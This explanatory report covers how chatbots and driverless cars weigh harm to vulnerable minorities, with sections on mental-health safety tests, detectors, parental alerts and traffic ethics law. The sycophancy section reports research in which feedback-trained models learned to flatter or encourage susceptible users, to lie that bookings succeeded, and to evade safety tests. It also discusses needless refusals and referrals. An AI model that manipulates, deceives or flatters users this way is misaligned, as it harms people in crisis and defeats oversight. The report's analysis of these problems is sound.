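The evidence for MIRROR-Eval's judge is weaker. Six experts reviewed the red-flag definitions but not how the judge applied them. Only four agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when the user had a plan. The team revised the definitions after this feedback.

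Small errors by the judge would matter most for the safest chatbots. The judge checks 20 replies for nine kinds of red flag, which makes 180 decisions per conversation. If it wrongly reported a flag in 1% of them, a perfect chatbot would average 1.8 flags per conversation, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5. Errors that small can't explain the gap between 15.1 and 5.0, but they could easily change the order of the two best chatbots.

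### Testing the model or the product

The audit and the teenage study tested models outside the companies' consumer products. A product may add hidden instructions, filters and a memory of earlier conversations, so its users could be safer than the tests suggest. In the teenage study, a single added instruction produced the drop from 43.3% to 24.9%.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with the problem by updating the instructions given to the models on its own website, claude.ai. Other companies' apps built on the same models wouldn't automatically include these instructions. Testing the models without them can therefore warn other developers of problems, but it is a poor guide to how the models behave on claude.ai.

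The instructions a product gives its model can also cause harm. MIRROR-Eval's three Character.AI characters used the same default model, but at the first stage the bully averaged 4.6 shaming remarks per conversation and the best friend averaged 0.02. Testing only the model without a character would have missed this difference.

### What the laboratories publish

OpenAI builds its main safety tests from difficult real conversations, including some that its existing models handled imperfectly. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. Astra also improved on conversations in which the risk of self-harm emerges gradually, and on all six tests for users under 18. The main tests leave out the product's safeguards, while the under-18 tests keep teen protections on, so comparing their scores wouldn't show whether teenagers or adults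 are safer.

OpenAI warns that, because the cases are deliberately hard, the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. They can show whether a new model is better than the last one, but not how many people receive a bad reply. To estimate that, a company could check a random sample of the conversations its software flags as crises. If it flagged 10,000 a month and reviewers found bad replies in 10% of the sample, about 1,000 flagged conversations each month would contain one. Reviewers would also need to sample unflagged conversations to find crises the software missed.

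Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports tests of Claude 4.5 models on three kinds of invented request: clearly dangerous, harmless and ambiguous. The models responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of the clearly dangerous requests and refused at most 0.075% of the harmless ones. Reporting both figures is good practice, because a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss suicide with anyone, including researchers who study prevention. High scores on clearly dangerous requests are weak evidence that a model will notice indirect signs of risk, which the 18 chatbots in the teenage study missed about half the time.

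Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The instructions on claude.ai again improved its behaviour. These results cover harmful requests in general, and the card has separate sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating.

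Changes in grading can make progress hard to measure. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, the score for long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 94% for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for what the model says about its own role. If the two models were scored by different graders, the 30-point gain doesn't show how much safer the newer one is. Regrading the older model's replies with the updated graders would make the scores comparable.

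### From scores to injuries

A large gain on an automated test may correspond to a smaller one in clinicians' ratings. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the model's score on an automated test of difficult mental-health conversations from 27% to 92%, which means non-compliant replies fell by about 89%. It also reports that experts who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons used different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but the automated figure alone would be a misleading measure of progress since GPT-4o.

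Even clinicians' ratings measure the quality of a reply, not what happens to the person afterwards. Telling a teenager that she probably has post-traumatic stress disorder breaks a rule in the teenage study, but it might frighten her, have no effect or prompt her to see a doctor. Driving researchers can count simulated collisions and estimate injuries from impact speeds, but when a simulated user stops replying, that doesn't show whether a real person would have called a friend or attempted suicide.

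When companies release a new chatbot version to some users before others, they could study whether it reduces harm to at-risk users. With consent, they could ask at-risk users on both versions a week later whether they had contacted someone for help or needed emergency care. If 1% of at-risk users on the old version needed emergency care and the new version halved that, the study would need about 4,700 at-risk users on each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Deaths would be too rare to compare this way, but contact with a friend or doctor should be common enough to study with far fewer people.

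## Training and safeguarding chatbots for a small at-risk minority

A chatbot may flatter or encourage someone in a crisis partly because its developer trained it on what most people like. The developer can change the training or add safeguards that detect at-risk users and treat them differently. These users are a tiny share of a huge audience, so they have little effect on averages across all users, and a detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk.

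### What most users like

After a language model learns to write by predicting text, companies train it further on feedback. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more common. The score can reflect accuracy, safety or how much people liked the reply.

Suppose a more flattering style makes conversations 0.1 points better for 98% of users and 3 points worse for the other 2%, who might be entering a manic episode and need someone to question their plans. The average changes by 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 3, or +0.038, so training encourages flattery. If the 2% count more than about 1.6 times as much as other users, the sum becomes negative and training discourages flattery. At double weight, for example, the sum is 0.098 − 0.12, or −0.022.

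Real feedback often records only whether a user liked a reply, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and not how much the reply helped or hurt them. In the example, flattery would get 98 thumbs-up for every 2 thumbs-down, and the 2% would need a weight above 49 to outvote everyone else. Asking raters to choose between two replies has the same drawback, because a rater who found the flattering reply slightly annoying and one who found it devastating count equally.

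Both calculations also assume that the people harmed by flattery dislike it, but someone in a manic episode may love being told their plan is brilliant.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

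The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, its account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and followed the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision.

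A small trial, like a random sample of messages, includes too few at-risk users for their complaints to noticeably lower the average rating. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when trial users like the model. Such a block works better here than a modest harm weight, because it doesn't require at-risk users' ratings to outweigh everyone else's.

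### Learning whom to flatter

A model trained on approval may also learn to treat susceptible users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users. In one task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few gave them to encouragement. The team repeatedly collected ratings and trained the model on them.

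Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. An example with invented ratings shows why this behavior earns the model a higher reward.

| How the chatbot behaves | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | +1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
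| Encouragement only for the 2% | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

Giving the susceptible users' ratings more weight would make this worse. If their ratings count ten times as much, the advantage of targeting them over giving everyone sound advice grows from 0.04 to 0.40 (before rescaling the weights). A harm weight has to multiply the harm done to a person, and a thumbs-up doesn't measure that.

The susceptible users in the experiment were fairly easy to recognise, because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the model still learned to target them when the team removed the hints of gullibility.

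Standard tests of flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on those tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a task where the chatbot's booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips, whereas without the filter it had learned to lie that the booking had succeeded.

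The team used only simulated users, and it wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might be undermining people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. In some conversations, Claude enthusiastically agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. This correlation suggests that approval is a poor guide in the conversations where a bad reply matters most, though it doesn't prove that training on ratings caused the behaviour.

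### Training for the worst-served raters

A developer can apply worst-group training to ratings by sorting raters into groups, learning a separate reward score for each group, and training the chatbot to raise the lowest score instead of the average. In the flattery example, flattery changes the score by +0.1 for most users and −3 for the other 2%, so this method avoids it. Like maximin, the method would still avoid flattery if the 2% lost only 0.01 points.

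Maximising the lowest rating suits minorities who know what is good for them but get outvoted, such as people who want plain answers when most raters like long ones. It doesn't suit the susceptible users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. They rate sound advice −1 and encouragement +1, so the method would lead the chatbot to encourage them.

Clinicians' grades could replace at-risk users' own ratings in training. Encouragement would then score badly however much the user enjoyed it, and a harm weight would train the model away from it. The grades would be imperfect, since the experts who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Williams and colleagues point out a different advantage of paid raters, which is that the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it and so can't tailor its flattery to them.

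A simpler step is to stop asking people in a crisis to rate replies. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes a test in which a simulated teenager hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two replies the teenager preferred. If OpenAI trains on such answers, ChatGPT may learn to give the replies that people prefer during a psychotic episode.

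Better training examples can also reduce flattery. Anthropic changed the examples it uses to train its models on relationship advice, and Claude Opus 4.7 was half as likely as Opus 4.6 to flatter users who asked for such advice. Flattery also decreased in other kinds of conversation.

### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of three kinds of risk. The last column applies the October 2025 percentages to ChatGPT's audience in September 2026, which Common Sense Media put at more than a billion weekly users.

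| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. The suicide figure counts only people who are explicit, so it would miss someone who hints at a plan.

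### Seven false alarms for every true one

These percentages make targeted safeguards difficult. Suppose a detector for suicidal users has 90% sensitivity (recall) and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of other users unflagged. Of a million users, 1,500 are at risk, and it flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people, so only 12% of its flags are correct.

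OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table compares the detector above with two stricter ones. All the accuracy figures are invented.

| Per million users | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
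| 60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |
| 40% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 600 | 900 | 100 | 86% |

How strict the detector should be depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose showing a hotline number does 2 units of good for an at-risk user and 0.01 units of harm to anyone flagged by mistake. The sensitive detector then does a net good of about 2,600 units, and the strictest one about 1,200. If alerting a relative does 5 units of good for an at-risk user and 5 units of harm to anyone flagged by mistake, alerts from the sensitive detector do a net harm of about 43,000 units, while alerts from the strictest one do a net good of about 2,500. A company could therefore use a low threshold for showing hotline numbers and a much higher one for alerting relatives.

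With a billion weekly users, the sensitive detector would raise 11.3 million flags a week. If a person spent two minutes checking each one, the work would occupy about 9,400 people full-time. OpenAI's review team is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

OpenAI has also said that its software sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was. The company adjusted the thresholds in response, which will probably also produce more false alarms.

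### Protecting everyone or only some

A company can avoid having to detect at-risk users by changing how the chatbot treats everyone. In the flattery example, removing flattery for all 100 users would prevent the 2 at-risk users from losing 6 points in total, but the other 98 would lose 9.8 points in total. Removing it only for users flagged by the sensitive detector would prevent a loss of 5.4 points and cause a loss of about 0.1. Without a harm weight, the targeted safeguard is clearly better.

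The universal safeguard also protects the people whom the detector misses. It is the better choice if harm to at-risk users counts more than about 16 times as much as harm to others, or about 3 times if the detector finds only half of the at-risk users. It is better at any weight if typical users enjoy flattery only for a moment and don't really benefit from it. This makes a strong case for reducing flattery for everyone, but a weaker one for universal restrictions on useful things, such as medication advice.

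Some broad safeguards have little effect. OpenAI announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT, but Common Sense Media saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Each came in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread nearly 400 prompts over several conversations in three-hour sessions got none.

Crisis routing is a targeted safeguard, and its false alarms do little harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations that show signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. A person flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though it may be slower or more guarded than they wanted.

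The next month, OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines had become 65% less frequent in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less frequent in those about emotional dependence. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them against its own guidelines. It had also updated the main model and expanded access to hotlines, so the figures don't show how much routing contributed.

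### Guessing a user's age

Safeguards are easier to target by age than by crisis because far more users are under 18 than in crisis. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced software that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, using signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. When the software flags someone as possibly under 18, ChatGPT adds protections.

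According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, the software classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so roughly 12 million of them would not have received the protections. If the software also misjudged 1% of 900 million adults, it would wrongly restrict 9 million people. About 91% of its restrictions would still be correct, compared with 12% for the sensitive crisis detector.

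Common Sense Media's tests were less encouraging. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, discussed middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never switched on the teen protections. Test accounts may differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect the software, so this doesn't contradict the 12% figure. But ignoring a user who says they are 13 is hard to defend, since an adult who falsely said so would only have to complete an age check.

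TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the feature put some adults in teen mode, and that they felt proving their age invaded their privacy. Adults can correct the mistake by verifying their age with OpenAI, but someone who has been discussing an illness or a divorce may be reluctant to attach an identity document to the account.

### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can limit how the teenager uses it and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders and said that alerts would share limited information (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

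Common Sense Media tested these alerts with more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. Simulated teenagers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, which may explain some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. In separate tests that lasted weeks, parents received four alerts, including one three days after the first serious disclosure.

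A high threshold for alerting parents would be a good reason to stay silent about a vague hint, especially as even a correct alert can be dangerous if it goes to the wrong parent. One of the simulated teenagers lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if he found out. But a high threshold doesn't explain silence when a teenager explicitly asks for a suicide plan. When a parent is abusive, a company might do better to help the teenager reach another adult than to send nothing.

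Alerts also depend on families setting them up. Teenagers choose whether to link their accounts and can unlink them at any time. Common Sense Media says parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or use them. A teenager whose parents pay little attention may be both at higher risk and less likely to have a linked account.

### Missed referrals and needless ones

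Common Sense Media also compared ChatGPT's replies to teenagers before and after the August launch. Child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the organization's mental-health prompts needed a referral to a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource.

| Replies to these 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
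| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After OpenAI launched the new teen features, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The features may not be the cause, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests.

After the launch, ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of the prompts needed one. It was making many unnecessary referrals while missing a quarter of the necessary ones. Adjusting a threshold can't fix both errors, so OpenAI would have to make the chatbot better at recognising who needs help.

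Giving a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it is a small nuisance, but a teenager who sees it repeatedly may learn to skip the message before they ever need it. A needless refusal does more harm because the person doesn't get the information they came for. Such refusals were very rare in Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5 models.

### When caution harms at-risk users

Caution may also harm at-risk users, though people who argue for it usually assume that these users benefit while typical users bear the burden. A person who has finally told someone about suicidal thoughts may feel rejected if the chatbot ends the conversation. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites research that found abrupt refusals can cause distress. One of the 2,428 Reddit posts in the study is by a person who had long depended on a chatbot and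 was upset when the platform changed. The posts come from forums about AI dangers and chatbot addiction, so they can't show how common such distress is.

Giving more weight to at-risk users can strengthen the case against a cautious safeguard. Suppose a refusal leads 40% of at-risk users to seek help, which does each of them 3 units of good, but leaves the other 60% alone with their thoughts, which does each of them 3 units of harm. The average effect is 1.2 − 1.8, or −0.6, and giving these users ten times the weight changes it to −6. A developer who cares more about these users therefore needs to know how they react to each safeguard, and can't assume that the most cautious one is best for them.

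The chatbot can refuse to describe suicide methods but continue the conversation and ask whether the person is safe. Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the prompts that needed a referral contained a question before the August launch, often about the teenager's safety, but only 13% did afterwards.

Asking users directly can also make a detector more accurate without collecting more data on everyone. Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 people flagged by the sensitive detector whether they are thinking of suicide. If 80% of the at-risk users and 10% of the others say yes, that leaves 1,080 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so just over half of the remaining flags are correct. The 270 at-risk users who say no can still get a hotline number and a more careful model.

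## Who sets the weights: laws, ethics commissions and public opinion

Companies still choose most harm weights. Governments and expert groups have set some limits for driverless cars, for example by forbidding them to choose between potential victims by age, but almost none of these rules include a numerical weight. Public surveys don't establish one either, and people answer differently when asked about a car they might buy.

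### What Germany forbids

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to write ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty rules. Under these, the state should license driverless cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and the cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If an accident is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Those who create the risks of traffic also "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

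The Commission was less clear about how many people a car should save. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Kirchmair (2023) reports in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the Commission's members couldn't agree on a consistent explanation. One argument in their report is that nobody knows in advance who will be hurt, so programming that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. This argument doesn't justify a harm weight that makes pedestrians safer by putting passengers at greater risk.

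Germany turned part of this into law in 2021. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the statute allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if they have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. When the car can't avoid endangering someone's life, the system may not weight people by "personal characteristics". The official reasons in the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), give the same examples of such characteristics as the Commission. The statute leaves out the ban on offsetting victims, so it neither forbids nor requires a car to save the larger group. Kirchmair considers this a serious gap.

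The ban probably doesn't rule out a higher weight for pedestrians. Being on foot is a temporary role in traffic, unlike age or sex, and the Commission asked for special care around vulnerable road users. A higher weight for wheelchair users is more doubtful, because using a wheelchair usually reflects a person's physical constitution. The ban covers only unavoidable danger to life, so a car may still give wheelchair users extra room on an ordinary street. But the Munich planner scores ordinary and dangerous situations with the same formula. Developers who gave wheelchair users extra weight in such a planner might have to switch it off at some level of danger, which the statute doesn't specify.

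A 2022 decree comes closest to setting a numerical limit. Before it, a Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians. According to Kirchmair, the decree says that when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not treat the other people's protection as less important. The weight given to a person outside the car, divided by the weight given to an occupant, must therefore be at least 1, so 10 would comply but 0.9 would not.

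### No group worse off

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group appointed by the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommends that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. This is part of Recommendation 1, which applies separately to every new model and software update. A company therefore can't offset a dangerous version with a safe one, or an increase in injuries with lower emissions.

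The rule forbids some changes that would reduce total deaths. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The car saves 900 lives overall but fails Recommendation 1.

The recommendation still leaves a company a lot of freedom. Suppose human drivers would injure 5 passengers and 10 pedestrians a year. Late braking (1 passenger and 6 pedestrians injured), early braking (3 and 5) and hair-trigger braking (4.5 of each) would all comply. An update that moved from early to late braking would also comply, although it would injure one more pedestrian a year, because the comparison is with human drivers and not with the previous version.

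A stricter baseline could settle the choice. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the report but wanted a stronger baseline. It had previously called for cars at least as good as most safe drivers. If careful drivers would injure 3.5 passengers and 5.5 pedestrians, only early braking would comply. A demanding baseline for each group can therefore serve some of the purpose of a harm weight without anyone having to choose the weight.

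Regulators would need a long time to check compliance if they relied on deaths alone. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. If one victim in fifty were a cyclist, human drivers would cover 3.7 billion miles for each cyclist killed, nearly fourteen times the distance in Waymo's published record. No company could drive that far before each update. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore also recommend collecting data on injuries, near-collisions and faults such as sudden braking.

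### Risk relative to time on the road

Recommendation 5 allows cars to reduce existing inequalities as well as avoid new harm. Researchers would compare each type of road user's share of the harm with its share of road use, and manufacturers could then adjust their cars to reduce large disparities. The group gives no figures, so those below are invented. They assume average speeds of 40 km/h for cars, 5 km/h for pedestrians and 15 km/h for cyclists.

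| | Share of hours on the road | Share of deaths | Deaths relative to hours | Deaths relative to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 75% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Pedestrians | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 14.3 |
| Cyclists | 5% | 15% | 3.00 | 6.35 |

Cyclists account for 15% of the deaths and 5% of the hours travelled, a ratio of 3. Per hour, they are 5.6 times as likely to die as car occupants. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in hours, which makes cyclists the worst-off group here, but they don't defend that choice. Per kilometre, pedestrians are worse off because they take longer to cover the distance. A regulator would have to choose the unit before deciding which group needs the most help.

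The group recommends that cars slow down for cyclists and give them more space, even if other road users get less. It claims this would only correct an inequality partly caused by human drivers, without valuing cyclists' safety above that of others.

Whether a car needs a priority weight to move over for a cyclist depends on how the move changes each person's risk. Suppose it lowers the cyclist's chance of serious injury by 5 in a billion and raises an occupant's by 3 in a billion. A car that weights equal injuries equally will move over without a priority weight. If the move lowers the cyclist's risk by only 2 in a billion, the same car will stay where it is. A car that still moves over is weighting the cyclist's injury at least 1.5 times as much as the occupant's, which is a priority weight even if it isn't called one. This needn't imply that the cyclist is worth more as a person, but a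 developer still has to choose the size of the weight and justify it.

The group also requires that such help not raise the total harm to any other category above its current level. This stops cars from protecting cyclists regardless of the harm to others. It still allows levelling down, since the levelled-down policy, which injures 5 people in each group, would comply.

### What binding law asks for

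Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft, under which cars should take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation on the draft would run until 9 September 2026 and that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027.

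The word "disproportionate" makes the British draft weaker than the European recommendation. If pedestrian injuries rose from 10 to 10.5 a year while passenger injuries fell from 5 to 1, the car would fail the European test, but a minister might decide it met the British one. The Department for Transport writes that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The principle would match that aim better without the word.

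The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it, mainly because officials must authorise a car before it has driven far enough on British roads to provide reliable statistics. Police data are also unreliable in some regions. These are good reasons not to require proof from crash counts before launch, but a regulator could still ask which harm weights the software uses, since the company knows them from the first day.

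The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't specify how much extra weight these people should get. An amendment has postponed this duty until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exam marking, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Driverless cars mostly fall under separate vehicle law, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, so the duty often won't cover pedestrians or people who use a chatbot in a crisis.

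Negligence law comes closer to a calculation. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, describe a formula that courts use to assess whether someone should have foreseen a risk. A person or company may be liable for failing to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. The rule for braking thresholds has the same structure.

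Kraus and colleagues apply the formula to a child who runs into the road after a ball. They value a death at 1,869,000 and a serious injury at 162,000. On a quiet street, stopping has a burden of 28,000 and the expected loss is 1,162,965, so the car should have stopped. On a busy highway, stopping has a burden of 1,878,000 because the car behind would run into the passengers, and the expected loss is 868,190, so the car is not liable for hitting the child.

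The highway result depends on a questionable assumption. The burden is slightly more than the value of a death, so it seems to be based on a passenger's death being almost certain, while the child's expected loss includes only a 45% chance of death. If the passenger's chance of death were 40%, the burden would fall to about 757,000 and the formula would favour stopping. A company could make its decision look reasonable by discounting the risk to only one of them.

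The formula could also apply to chatbots, since Kraus and colleagues intend their approach for any system that makes decisions without human input. With the sensitive crisis detector described earlier, failing to show a flagged user a hotline number carries an expected loss of 0.24 units, while the burden of showing it is under 0.01, so leaving it out would be hard to defend.

| Standard | Status | Does it demand numbers? |
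|---|---|---|
| German statute and decree | In force | No, but the decree implies a minimum ratio of 1 between outsiders and occupants |
| European Recommendations 1 and 5 | Advice | Yes, injury rates for each group, but no weights |
| British safety principles | Draft | No |
| EU AI Act's duty on vulnerable groups | Postponed | No |
| Negligence | In force, applied after someone is hurt | In principle, for each case |

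### What people say they want

The best-known survey on the subject is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose who a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. As Kirchmair describes, more than two million people gave their opinions on cases that varied the size of each group and included children, elderly people, doctors and homeless people. Most wanted the car to save five people even if one person died as a result. They also tended to favour the young over the old, which German law forbids a car to do.

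Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published six online surveys of Americans in 2016. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to buy a car that would protect them and their families, and they were about a third as likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to sacrifice passengers in such cases. This supports the worry that strict rules could slow the adoption of safer cars, although people may not buy what they say they would in a survey.

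These questions concern deaths that are certain to happen, while a harm weight mostly affects tiny risks in ordinary traffic. The German survey is therefore more relevant because it covered everyday manoeuvres, but its findings aren't enough to set a weight. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues on the cars' overall safety, which suggests that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

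For the British government, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied public views in greater depth through six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They tended to describe good driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by injury statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. A regulator can learn from such discussions what people expect to see on the road, but someone still has to turn the answers into weights.

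### Should opinion set the weights?

The strongest reason to ask the public is that a priority weight depends on a moral judgement that crash data can't settle. Engineers have no special authority to make that judgement, and the people who will live with the risk have a reason to be heard. Kirchmair also thinks ignoring clear results from well-designed studies would be a mistake, partly because most people should be able to accept how the cars are programmed.

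Weights set by majority opinion can be unfair to minorities. If most voters travel by car, they may choose a low weight for cyclists. A survey like the Moral Machine, which let people rank doctors above homeless people, can produce answers that the law should not follow. Its participants were also volunteers on a website, not a representative sample.

Kirchmair also objects that the dilemmas were designed for a different purpose. In a 1951 example by the German lawyer Hans Welzel, a railway official diverts a runaway wagon away from a crowded train, killing three workers. Welzel wanted to know whether the official was culpable. Forgiving someone for a decision made in seconds is different from programming a million cars to do the same, so people's reactions to such cases can't simply be turned into software.

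A better survey would ask people to choose between policies based on their expected injuries, such as the three levels of braking, because each choice implies a range of weights for pedestrians. If 40% chose late braking, 35% early braking and 25% hair-trigger braking, the middle respondent's weight would be between 2 and 3. A regulator could compare that range with the weight a company uses.

### Who should decide?

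Engineers know how each change affects misses and false alarms, and they already set weights by default when they pick a loss or a threshold. But nobody elected them to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear, and their employers have an interest in pleasing passengers, as the Mercedes announcement showed. Letting each user choose would be even worse for pedestrians, who have no say in the settings of other people's cars.

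Kirchmair argues that the state has to decide, because the European Convention on Human Rights obliges it to protect life. Regulators can bind every company equally, and voters can hold the government responsible. But regulators depend on companies for information, and advisory bodies can be one-sided. The German Commission included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of Germany's automobile club, but nobody from a cycling or pedestrian organisation.

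Citizen panels could balance this. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that deliberative research gives people time to learn about a subject and discuss trade-offs before they form a view. In 2018, Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* brought together more than 150 people in five British towns and cities for three workshops each. A panel that size could discuss whether a cyclist's injury should count for more than a passenger's, and roughly how much more, but it couldn't fill in a cost matrix with 342 entries.

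Dividing the work seems most defensible. Injury researchers would estimate severity, a legislature or regulator would set a range for the priority weight after consulting a panel that includes pedestrians and cyclists, and engineers would turn both into thresholds and training losses. For chatbots, people who have been through a mental-health crisis should be on the panel, since other people may misjudge which safeguards help.

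### What outsiders would need to see

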